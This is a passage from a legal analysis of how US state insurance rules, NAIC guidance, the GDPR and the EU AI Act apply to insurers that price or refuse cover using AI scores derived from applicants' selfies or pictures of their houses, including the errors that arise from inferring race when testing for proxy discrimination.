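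The change was statistically significant for all 34 companies with the corrected formula, but for none with the usual one. At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, for example, the coefficient changed by 12.5% in both calculations, but the corrected margin of error was almost twelve times smaller. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 companies whose coefficients changed by more than 10%, a threshold they chose.

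The correction is valuable, but the results don't justify calling those 16 companies proxy discriminators. The analysis again used premiums, not claims, as the outcome. It found that premiums in mostly non-white areas are higher than past losses explain, but it did not show that past losses predict claims because of race, which Prince and Schwarcz's definition would require.

The simpler comparison is more convincing, though not conclusive. At every company, the driver would pay $34 to $158 more a year in a mostly non-white area than in a white area with similar past losses. But the loss figures were from 2012 to 2014 and covered all insurers together, and the industry disputed that they properly measured each company's risk. Huang and Hooker present the data to illustrate their method, not to judge any insurer.

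They also propose reversing the burden of proof. In an ordinary significance test, an insurer with few customers can pass because there isn't enough evidence against it. Under their proposal, it would pass only if the data showed that any difference was within an agreed limit. If the data were inconclusive, the result would be "insufficient information". That would suit photo-based scores, which insurers may first try on small groups.

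### Errors from guessing race

Because insurers rarely know their customers' race, Colorado's draft required them to infer it from names and addresses. The method, called BIFSG, starts with the racial make-up of people who share the customer's surname, then adjusts for first name and neighbourhood. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White people share a customer's surname. If 0.3% of all Black people but only 0.1% of all White people live in her area, the estimated probability that she is Black rises from 50% to 75%, before any adjustment for her first name.

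Xin and colleagues checked the method against the records of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had reported their own race. Of those it labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. It labelled about 32% of Black voters as White.

Such mistakes tend to make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose Black customers pay $100 more than everyone else. With the North Carolina error rates, the group labelled Black is 74% Black and the group labelled White is about 11% Black, so the measured difference is only about $63. Likewise, a true 6% difference in premiums would be measured as 3.8%, which is below Colorado's 5% threshold.

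But the errors can also exaggerate a difference. When Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average motor insurance quotes, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' using self-reported race. Mixing up the groups should have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it was $3.42.

This is probably because the method relies on neighbourhoods. It tends to label White people in mostly Black areas as Black, and Black people in mostly White areas as White. The label therefore partly measures where someone lives, which also affects the price of motor insurance. For Hispanic voters, the measured difference was slightly too small instead.

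The size of the exaggeration may differ in life insurance. Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average quote for their postcode, age group and gender, so location influenced the premiums unusually strongly. Life insurers price mainly on age and health. Still, the study shows that an auditor can't assume the error is always in one direction, so a result near the legal threshold would be weak evidence for or against an insurer.

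### Why photographs are a hard case

An application form records each fact separately, so an insurer can delete the answer about sex or test whether occupation is acting as a proxy for it. A photograph mixes such facts together. For example, the skin below the eyes, which strongly influenced the FAHR-Face survival score, can show age, illness, tiredness and skin colour in the same few pixels. Converting the picture to black and white would hide some information about race, but also the yellow tint of jaundice. The 768 numbers inside the model are no easier to separate, because training did not assign one number to race and another to health.

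An auditor can still test the finished score by regressing claims on it, first without race and then with it. If adding race reduced the score's coefficient by 30%, that would suggest that a substantial part of the score's predictive power came from race. But the insurer would not know what to change in the model.

The house labels in the Polish study behind case 4 were easier to examine because an auditor with data on ethnicity could test them one at a time, and the insurer could drop any that turned out to be a proxy. An insurer that trained a model to estimate expected claims directly from the picture would have no such labels to test or drop.

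The discrimination-free price looks more promising because it does not require removing the trait from the photograph. The insurer could estimate what a person with a given face would cost for each value of the trait, then average the results. But this method requires enough people with similar faces and different values of the trait. If everyone with the feature in the worked example had the trait and nobody else did, the data could not show whether the extra cost of 400 came from the feature or the trait.

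Sex comes close to this extreme. To calculate a discrimination-free price for a woman, the insurer would have to estimate the cost of insuring a man with her face, and its data would contain few such men or none. The model would still produce an estimate, but one based mostly on its built-in assumptions. The problem may be less severe for race, since people who describe their race differently can look alike.

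An insurer could instead force the model to give every group the same average score, but that could remove real information about health. If one racial group has more untreated heart disease because its members get worse medical care, a score that detects heart disease will be higher for that group even if the model does not use race. Equalising the averages would make the score less accurate about an illness that a life insurer may lawfully consider. Some people would accept a less accurate score to avoid charging the group more for its worse care, but their argument concerns disparate impact rather than proxy discrimination.

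The right adjustment also depends on where the insurer operates. An American life insurer that prices by sex can include sex in its pricing model, and the photo score is then less likely to stand in for it. An EU insurer could use data on sex only to find and remove the influence of sex.

An insurer that collects selfies could also use them to infer race. Software might do this more accurately from faces than from names and addresses, and researchers studying loan approvals have already used images as a benchmark. But many people would find classifying applicants by race from their faces worse than the problem it was meant to solve, and in Europe the insurer would also be processing special category data. Where the law allows it, asking a sample of customers to report their race voluntarily would be less intrusive and probably more accurate.

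Even with perfect labels, small groups would remain a problem. The FAHR-Face survival test, for example, included few Black patients. Deaths are far rarer among life insurance customers than among cancer patients, so an insurer might wait years for enough deaths in a minority group to tell whether its score was a proxy for race.

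## US state insurance rules on external data and predictive models

Under the laws covered so far, an applicant has to show that a photo-based score falls into a category such as health data or genetic information, or connect it to a protected trait. In some US states the category doesn't matter, because the rules cover any outside data an insurer uses, which regulators call external consumer data, and any score built from it. Colorado and New York have the most detailed rules, and regulators in both states had photographs or bodily measurements in mind when they wrote them.

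### Colorado's definition

Colorado's 2021 statute covers any data source that an insurer uses to supplement traditional underwriting or other insurance practices, or to establish "lifestyle indicators". Its examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits, locations and home ownership. It also covers models that use these sources. The statute applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims, so it covers refusals as well as premiums.

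The statute does not mention photographs, but its list gives only examples. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator issued a regulation for life insurers that added biometric data to the list, along with risk scores that an insurer or vendor derives from the listed data or similar data. The mortality score in case 3 fits this definition well. A selfie is at least similar to the listed data, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its model cannot identify anyone and therefore uses no biometric data, although that argument works under some privacy laws. The definition depends on what the insurer uses the data for, so it does not matter that the applicant uploaded the picture herself.

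The insurer in case 3 has a better argument under one of the statute's exemptions. Life, disability and long-term-care insurers may still use medical, family-history, disability and behavioural information about a specific person if it has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to the risk of death or illness, and the insurer could argue that its score qualifies. But life insurers want biometric data mainly to predict deaths, so if every such score were exempt, the regulator would have achieved almost nothing by adding biometric data to the definition. The exemption makes more sense if it covers a recorded diagnosis but not a model's estimate.

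### The traits Colorado protects

In Colorado, insurers may not use external data in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. The list does not include health, age or genetic information. Colorado can therefore regulate a score derived from a photograph of someone's face without deciding whether it is health data, but an applicant cannot object under this rule merely because the score reveals something about her health.

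Under the statute, discrimination is unfair only if the data or model correlates with a protected trait and its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait. That outcome must also exceed a "reasonable correlation" with the underlying insurance practice, including its losses and costs.

Suppose a face score adds $60 a year more to the average Black customer's premium than to the average White customer's, but the difference in expected claims supports only $40. The first two conditions are met, and the dispute is about the remaining $20. The statute doesn't specify how large an excess is unreasonable. The statistical test that Colorado drafted in 2023 would have set a threshold for life insurers.

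This standard is stricter than ordinary actuarial justification, because a score can predict claims and still make one group's premiums too high. However, it may miss proxy discrimination. In the earlier example, a harmless facial feature predicted claims only because people with a restricted trait often had it. If the insurer ignores the trait, people with the trait pay an average of 230 and have expected claims of 500, while everyone else pays 130 and has expected claims of 100. The difference in premiums is much smaller than the difference in claims, so the insurer could argue that the negative outcome does not exceed the correlation with losses. The regulator could answer that a correlation isn't "reasonable" if it exists only because of the restricted trait. The statute's wording allows both readings.

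### What Colorado insurers must do

Under the 2023 regulation, a life insurer that uses external data must have a governance system overseen by its board. It must keep an inventory of its external data and models, document how it tests them, and report to the regulator every year. It remains responsible when a vendor supplies the score. It also needs a process for giving customers enough information to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. This information could help the applicant in case 1 more than the inventory, which she will probably never see.

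As first issued, the regulation required life insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race. The insurer in case 3 therefore had to check its mortality scores for racial differences but not for sex differences, although the statute protects both traits.

Colorado extended the regulation to private motor insurance and health benefit plans in October 2025. It now covers the insurer in case 4, whose picture of a house easily meets the general definition. The house could be a proxy for ethnicity or religion, both of which Colorado protects.

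### New York's circular letters

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers in the state, has dealt with similar issues in circular letters that explain how it interprets existing insurance law. In 2019, it raised concerns about applicants' photographs in a letter addressed only to life insurers. A second letter, issued in July 2024, covers underwriting and pricing by insurers generally, including motor insurers.

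The 2024 letter defines external data broadly, as information that supplements traditional underwriting or pricing, acts as a proxy for it, or identifies lifestyle indicators. The definition excludes a few established sources, such as motor vehicle reports and the information exchange run by MIB. The letter covers AI systems separately, so an insurer that built its own face model would not fall outside the letter by arguing that the selfie came from the applicant and was not external data.

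New York's protected traits include race, colour, creed, national origin, sex, marital status and disability. As in Colorado, health is not a protected trait in itself. State law restricts life insurers from treating people differently because of disability, impairment or disease, but allows different treatment based on sound actuarial principles or on actual or reasonably anticipated experience.

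The department expects insurers to test external data and AI systems for discrimination in three steps:

1. The insurer checks whether the data or system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on customers in similar situations.
2. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation.
3. If there is one, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs, and switches to it if it exists.

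The third step goes further than Colorado's statute. Suppose the insurer in case 3 finds that its score excludes more women than men but passes the second step because it predicts deaths. The insurer would still have to check whether blood tests and a questionnaire would predict deaths about as well with a smaller gap between women and men. If so, it should use them instead.

New York also expects more evidence than many states. The insurer's analysis should show a clear, statistically significant and rational relationship between each variable and the risk. The insurer in case 1 would struggle to show this because, as discussed earlier, the effects are small and the studies were of patients. It is also harder to show that a relationship is rational when no one knows why the model predicts deaths.

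### Specific reasons and vendors' secrets

When a New York life insurer refuses an applicant or charges them more because of disability, impairment or disease, it must tell them that they can ask for the specific reasons. Under the circular letters, those reasons should include details of all the information the insurer based its decision on and the source of that information. An insurer can't justify a vague answer by saying that its vendor considers the algorithm a trade secret.

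This would let the woman in case 1 learn that the insurer raised her premium because a named vendor's model estimated her age at 58 from her selfie. She could then send medical evidence, or ask whether make-up or poor lighting had affected the estimate. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not guarantee that she would be told the estimate.

Case 3 raises the same difficulty here as it does under the state laws based on Model 670, because nobody knows why the applicant's face received a high score. The insurer could claim that it satisfies the duty by naming the photograph, the vendor and the score. The applicant has the better argument that this is not enough, since insurers could otherwise satisfy the duty most easily by using the least explainable model. But the insurer might first dispute that the duty applies, because its score identifies no impairment or disease.

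The letters are also legally weaker than regulations, and an insurer could argue in court that the department has asked for more than the Insurance Law requires. That argument looks stronger against the search for less discriminatory methods than against the duty to give specific reasons, which has a clear basis in the statute. Many insurers will follow the letters anyway because the department regularly examines insurers.

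### The NAIC's model bulletin

Most states have no rules this detailed, but by early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had issued a version of the AI bulletin that the NAIC adopted in December 2023, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

The bulletin applies to machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or other outputs that influence decisions. All four test cases involve such a system, regardless of whether the model uses a face, a house or a prescription record. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, with controls that match the risk to consumers. They should also check vendors before buying from them and, where appropriate, seek contracts that allow audits and require cooperation with regulators.

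The bulletin reminds insurers that existing laws, such as those on unfair discrimination, still apply when AI makes or supports a decision, and tells them what a regulator may ask to see. It creates no new prohibition, so if a state's unfair-discrimination law does not cover a refusal based on a mortality score, the bulletin does not prohibit it either. Its main value is that an insurer that bought a face model without testing it would struggle to explain this to an examiner.

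### The 12-state pilot

The NAIC has also been developing standard questions for examiners to ask about AI. Twelve states began testing them in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as separate questionnaires, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

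Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were due to take part in the pilot and that industry trade groups had criticised the project heavily before it began. The working group later renamed the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement". According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the change was meant to reduce confusion, since the document is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

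Version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) prepared for a meeting at the end of August, has four parts. In the first, an insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each area of its business, how many models directly affect consumers, and what they are for. The others cover governance, high-risk models and the data the models use. The document applies to every line of insurance, so it could be used with the insurers in all four cases.

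A face score may involve two models. A neural network turns the photograph into a number, and a conventional pricing formula combines that number with other facts about the applicant. The supplement treats any model that "augment[s] or automate[s]" decisions about consumers as having a direct impact on them, so an insurer should count both when reporting its models. The regulator can also ask for an inventory that describes how the insurer uses each model and how risky the insurer considers it.

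Regulators can choose whether to ask the questions, examiners can shorten them, and the regulator may let the insurer decide which models are important enough to include. An insurer that treats its selfie model as a minor convenience could therefore avoid closer scrutiny. Regulators keep the answers confidential, so an applicant would not learn from the pilot whether her insurer scores photographs.

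The questions could still give regulators information that is hard to get otherwise. In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group that insurers typically say they do not use AI for underwriting or that they monitor it if they do. When they use it, he said, it usually turns unstructured information into structured data. Turning a selfie into a mortality score would fit that description. He also said that most of what he hears comes from conversations and that he had seen little documentation.

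Imsirovic also warned that a vendor can change how a system behaves without any action by the insurer. Suppose the insurer in case 3 declines the highest-scoring 3% of applicants, and the vendor then releases a version that gives everyone slightly higher scores. The same cut-off score might then exclude 5%, although nobody's health has changed. The supplement includes questions about how and how often insurers test vendors' systems, and the answers could reveal that a company tested the model only once.

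The working group planned to adopt the final supplement at the NAIC's Fall National Meeting in November. In early December, the NAIC's *Exposure Document Index* listed no version open for comment, which is consistent with adoption but does not confirm it.

### Why the vendor framework omits face scores in life insurance

State insurance regulators have much less power over vendors than over insurers. The NAIC's first attempt to change this, the draft *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (December 2025), required vendors to register before insurers could use their data or models for purposes such as pricing, underwriting or claims. The draft was not limited to particular lines of insurance. It also let states ask a vendor to file a model for review, with a description of possible proxies and the main factors behind its predictions.

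A company selling face scores to life insurers would have had to register under that draft. It would also have had trouble describing the main factors behind a mortality score, which might have given a regulator grounds to reject the model.

The framework then narrowed. In March 2026 the working group agreed to begin with pricing and underwriting, and its chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, said that "registry" was a better description than "registration", according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). The July draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), covers only property and casualty insurance and makes the registry voluntary. The NAIC describes this as the first phase of a broader framework. For now, the draft excludes the vendors in cases 1 and 3, which sell face scores to life insurers, and the vendor in case 2, whether the insurer sells life or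 health cover.

Case 4 is within the July draft because it concerns motor insurance. The draft counts the output of another company's model as data, so it would cover a vendor that sells house scores even if the vendor never gave the insurer its model. If the insurer built the model itself and only obtained the pictures from Google, it would be less clear whether the draft covers Google. The pictures would be data for a pricing model, but Google could say that it does not supply them for setting insurance rates.

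Registered vendors would have to describe their governance, list the insurers that bought their products, and report material changes. A senior leader would have to attest each year that the data and models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. A regulator worried about house scores could look up the vendor's listed customers instead of asking each motor insurer.

Vendors could decline to register, but if a vendor refused to give a regulator requested information, the regulator could stop insurers from using the vendor's product in that state. Insurers would also remain fully responsible for any vendor's score they used.

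The July draft covers customers in less detail. Vendors should explain how people can see and correct their records, but the draft does not require an insurer to tell a driver that a vendor scored her house. According to Carlton Fields, Nevada's regulators argued in August that consumers should be able to learn when an outside model affects them and what data it used, while the model's mathematics stays confidential. This distinction is sensible because the driver in case 4 can point out that the picture shows her neighbour's house without seeing the model's weights.

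The framework remained unsettled after the Fall National Meeting. On 16 November the working group released a version dated 4 November for another round of comments, which closes on 30 December 2026. The title still limits the framework to property and casualty insurance.

### California

In November 2026, California's insurance regulator announced an inquiry asking insurers how they use and govern AI, what vendors do for them and how AI has affected their operations. It has scheduled a public online workshop for 15 December, and answers are due on 30 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The regulator will use the results to decide whether it needs further consumer safeguards, transparency standards or guidance.

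The inquiry therefore changes no rule yet, but if the department asks about specific uses and publishes the answers, it could show whether any insurer scores applicants' faces. Case 4 is already much simpler under California's motor insurance rules. Under Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, insurers must base private motor rates on driving record, annual mileage, driving experience and other factors the state has approved by regulation. The appearance of a driver's house is not an approved factor, so a California insurer could not use the score to set her premium, however well it predicted accidents.

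### How the rules apply to the four cases

| Rule | Face scores in life insurance | House score in motor insurance | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado statute and regulation | Covered | Covered | Binding |
| New York circular letters | Covered | Covered since 2024 | Guidance on binding law |
| NAIC bulletin | Covered | Covered | Guidance in states that issue it |
| AI Risk Evaluation Supplement | Regulator may ask | Regulator may ask | Optional questions |
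| Vendor framework, July 2026 draft | Not covered | Covered | Draft with a voluntary registry |

In case 1, Colorado's rules cover the age estimate, but the applicant would need evidence that the surcharge falls too heavily on a protected group, not just that she was charged more for looking old. The racial difference in the research on face age could matter. If the age gap predicts deaths less well for Black applicants, charging everyone the same amount for an eight-year gap could cost Black customers more than their claims justify. In New York she could also demand the specific reason for the higher premium, and the insurer would have to support the size of the increase with evidence.

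These rules apply more readily to the syndrome flag in case 2 than most genetic-discrimination laws do, because nobody has to show that a photograph is a genetic test. Disability is a protected trait in both Colorado and New York, and many inherited syndromes are disabilities. As under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a flag that is usually wrong would probably not justify an automatic refusal.

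These rules are best suited to scores like the one in Case 3. They apply even though the score names no disease, and the insurer has to produce evidence about the model without waiting for the applicant to identify a condition. The insurer could still keep using the score if it has good evidence, finds no unjustified differences between groups and has no alternative that discriminates less.

The driver in case 4 has strong protection in California and reasonable protection in Colorado and New York. In a state with only the NAIC bulletin, her protection depends mainly on the ordinary rate rules and on whether the regulator notices the score.

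### The federal order against state AI rules

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, directed agencies to consider restricting some federal funding for states that have them, and called for a national law to override many of them. The Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that the order criticised is the state's general AI Act of 2024, not its 2021 insurance statute.

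An executive order can't cancel a state law on its own. The administration must base its lawsuits on the Constitution or an existing federal law, or get a new statute from Congress. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months after the president's warning, states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 also gives state insurance rules unusual protection from federal law. Courts may not read a federal statute as overriding a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. A general federal law on AI might therefore leave Colorado's insurance statute in place. The Act would not protect Colorado's statute from a constitutional challenge, such as a claim that the law pressures insurers to treat customers differently by race. Congress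 could also override state insurance rules by naming them in a statute.

The order could still influence states that have not yet acted, because a state considering rules like Colorado's now has to weigh the cost of a federal lawsuit, even one it would probably win. Rules that apply ordinary insurance law to any factor, whether or not AI produced it, are safer. California's limits on motor rates, for example, exclude the house score without mentioning AI.

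## European rules on automated decisions and high-risk AI

EU law also has rules that depend on what a system does, but they cover many industries besides insurance. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that computers make without human involvement. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. Both can apply to a face score whether or not it counts as health data, although its classification affects which exceptions an insurer can use.

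### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An insurer whose software declines everyone who scores above a cut-off, as in case 3, makes such decisions. It is less clear who makes the decision when a vendor supplies the score and the insurer's staff act on it.

That problem arose in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German company that sold the credit scores. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

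The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, because it had made no decision, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so companies must comply even if nobody objects.

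The ruling rested on a factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court set no threshold for how often decisions must follow the score. Suppose a life insurer buys mortality scores and its underwriters review the 300 applicants refused for scoring above the cut-off. If they overturn three refusals, the vendor's score has much the same role as SCHUFA's, but if they overturn 100, it is harder to say that the score determines the decision.

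SCHUFA was an independent company that chose how to calculate its scores, but when a vendor only runs software on an insurer's instructions, the insurer would normally be responsible for the score. An insurer that uses its own model can't avoid Article 22 by having an underwriter approve every result without checking it, because European regulators expect the reviewer to have real influence over the decision.

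Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision uses special category data, as it probably does in cases 1, 2 and 3, the company needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, as well as suitable safeguards. A life insurer therefore can't justify an automated face score just by saying that it needs one to price the policy. If it relies on consent, it must also let the applicant give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

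The effect on the applicant must also be significant. Refusing her life cover surely meets that test. In case 1, pricing her policy as if she were 58 would nearly double her premium, which is probably significant, but an 11% surcharge might not be. In case 4, a vendor's house score would be one factor among many and probably not a decision in itself. If the motor insurer's software set the whole premium, the insurer would still be making an automated decision, but it could rely on the contract exception if it showed that automation was necessary.

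The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept strict conditions for automated decisions that use special category data.

### What the insurer has to explain

The CJEU considered the right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment on BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. Yet the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good.

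The court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For a score like CK's, the company may satisfy this duty by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

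This approach works well in case 1. The insurer could tell the applicant that its model estimated her age at 58 from her selfie and that an estimate of 50 would have left her premium unchanged. She could reply with another photograph or medical evidence.

In case 3 the data are the photograph itself, and it is hard to say what change to it would be useful. Software could produce an altered picture of the applicant that scores below the cut-off, perhaps with smoother skin under her eyes. That might show her how to manipulate the score, but not whether anything is wrong with her health.

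The court recognised a right to an explanation of the result as well as the procedure, and said that complexity does not excuse a company from giving one. This weakens any argument that the insurer only has to explain the procedure, which it could do without knowing why the applicant's face scored highly. On a strict reading, an insurer that cannot explain a refusal should not automate it. Even a limited explanation would be useful if it revealed that the model was trained on data from cancer patients. The applicant can also ask for her score.

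### Life and health insurance in the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others, classed as high-risk. It applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An American company that sells face scores to European insurers must therefore comply.

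Annex III of the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this entry covers every step towards an offer, a refusal or a change in terms. The guidelines also treat long-term-care, accident and sickness policies as health insurance, so the entry probably covers disability-income insurance too.

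Under the draft, adding a human underwriter or splitting a system into parts does not change its classification, so a network that scores selfies and a formula that turns the score into a premium would together form one high-risk system. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. An insurer that brought a scan like Life Lens to the EU would therefore struggle to claim the exemption, even if the scan only selected health questions.

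The provider, usually the company that develops a system, defines its intended purpose. If an insurer used an age estimator designed for shops, or a research model such as FaceAge, to price life insurance, the insurer would take on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

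PensionsEurope (2026), an industry association, objects that the Commission is using the draft guidance to add personal pensions to a list that does not mention them. Hadjistyllis (2026) tells Europe's actuaries in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* that the guidelines will also determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act. That uncertainty matters more for conventional statistical formulas than for a neural network that scores faces, which is plainly an AI system. The draft is not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

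The European Commission expressly excludes motor insurance, so the house score in case 4 falls outside this entry. The Act's recitals give the danger of financial exclusion and discrimination as the reason for covering life and health insurance. Motor insurance can exclude people too, because it is compulsory and anyone who cannot afford it cannot lawfully drive. The boundary reflects a political judgment about which insurance matters most, and a motor insurer's model may be just as inaccurate or biased as a life insurer's.

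### Biometric data without identification

A face score may also be high-risk under a separate entry for biometric categorisation. The AI Act's definition of biometric data covers data from technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. Unlike the GDPR's definition, it does not require that the data can identify someone. A vendor therefore could not use Marshalkin's evidence that age estimators are poor at recognising individuals to show that its data falls outside this definition.

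Under one of the Act's recitals, the definition should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's, which gives the vendor some argument for a narrower reading. But the European Commission takes the broader view. Its examples include call-centre software that infers customers' emotions from their voices, whether or not anyone intends to identify them.

The biometric entry covers systems that infer a sensitive attribute from biometric data and sort people by it. Health, genetic data and ethnic origin count as sensitive attributes. The syndrome flag in case 2 fits well. The mortality score in case 3 probably fits once the insurer applies a cut-off, although a vendor might argue that a continuous score puts nobody in a category. The entry does not cover age estimation alone, because age is not a sensitive attribute under Article 9 of the GDPR. But calling the model in case 1 an age estimator would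 not help the insurer much, since the life-insurance entry would still apply.

This second route applies to every line of insurance, so a motor insurer that scanned drivers' faces for signs of illness would be using a high-risk system. The route does not cover the picture of the house in case 4 because it contains no biometric data about the driver.

Classification as a biometric system can also lead to a stricter check before a system goes on sale. Providers assess their own systems under the life and health insurance entry, but an outside body may have to assess a biometric system if the provider has not fully applied official technical standards.

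### The bans on biometric categorisation and social scoring

The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation covers inferences about race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. It does not cover health or genetic data, so it would not stop the insurers in cases 1, 2 and 3. But an insurer that guessed applicants' race from their selfies to test its score for bias might break the ban, unless it could rely on an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

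A second ban covers social scoring. It prohibits evaluating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated context. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission gives the example of a company that uses people's spending and financial information to decide whether they can have life insurance. But the Commission's guidelines permit insurance risk scoring that has a clearly defined purpose and complies with the law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

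Spending habits may well help predict how long people live, so the example suggests that predictive power alone does not make a score acceptable. Still, a selfie that an applicant submits for life insurance is a single picture, and the insurer has a legitimate interest in her mortality risk. Scoring years of her social media photographs would come much closer to the ban. In case 4, a house has no obvious connection with driving, but the insurer could cite its claims data as evidence of one, and a single street-level picture is hardly an evaluation over time.

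### Duties for high-risk systems

**Data and bias.** Providers of high-risk systems must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is intended for. A survival model trained only on radiotherapy patients would have difficulty meeting this standard if it were intended for healthy insurance applicants. The data must also suit the place where the system will be used, which matters here because the difference between the Dutch and American age gaps is unexplained. Providers must look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them.

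The 2026 amendments let companies use special category data, such as data on race, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough, and require them to delete the data afterwards. This permission is not limited to high-risk systems, so the motor insurer in case 4 could test whether its house score tracks ethnicity, though the amendments do not require it to. The amendments also bar companies from passing the data to other parties, which could make it difficult to use the kind of trusted third party that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Sex is not special category data, so an insurer does not need this permission to compare women's and men's scores.

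Under the human oversight requirement, staff must be able to understand a system's limits, notice problems and override its output. An underwriter who cannot tell why a face received a high score could still compare the score with blood tests and a medical history. But if the insurer introduced selfies to avoid medical examinations, the underwriter may have little to compare the score with, and the oversight could become a formality.

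The EU AI Act requires an insurer to complete an impact assessment before first using an AI system to assess or price life or health insurance. The insurer must describe who could be harmed, how staff will supervise the system and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must send the results to the authority that supervises the AI market. It may reuse parts of the risk assessment that the GDPR requires. The Act contains no rule that an insurer must abandon the system if the insurer finds a serious risk.

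Insurers that use a high-risk system must tell applicants so. Anyone significantly harmed by a resulting decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even if an underwriter made the final decision, so it could help an applicant whose case falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

These duties do not yet bind insurers or vendors. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 7 May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay them. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. It is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus and is separate from the unfinished changes to the GDPR.

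Legislators postponed the duties for uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027, citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The bans on social scoring and biometric categorisation have applied since 2 February 2025. National market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

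Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Under the recitals, one sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same model. A vendor that sells its face model to one life insurer in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to others without meeting those duties. Retraining the model on insurance applicants might count as a significant change and end the exemption, so the rule could discourage a vendor from replacing a model trained on cancer patients with a more suitable one. The GDPR still applies to old and new systems.

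### Systems outside the high-risk list

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, published its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* in August 2025. The opinion explains to supervisors how existing law applies to insurers' AI. It creates no new rules, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). The opinion excludes systems that the AI Act bans or classifies as high-risk, so it is relevant here mainly to case 4.

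*EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* summarises the consultation draft, under which insurers should treat customers fairly, make staff responsibilities clear, manage data properly, keep records and be able to explain outcomes, all in proportion to the risk. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing teams, describes the final opinion's documentation template as the closest thing any regulator has published to a worked example for non-life pricing AI.

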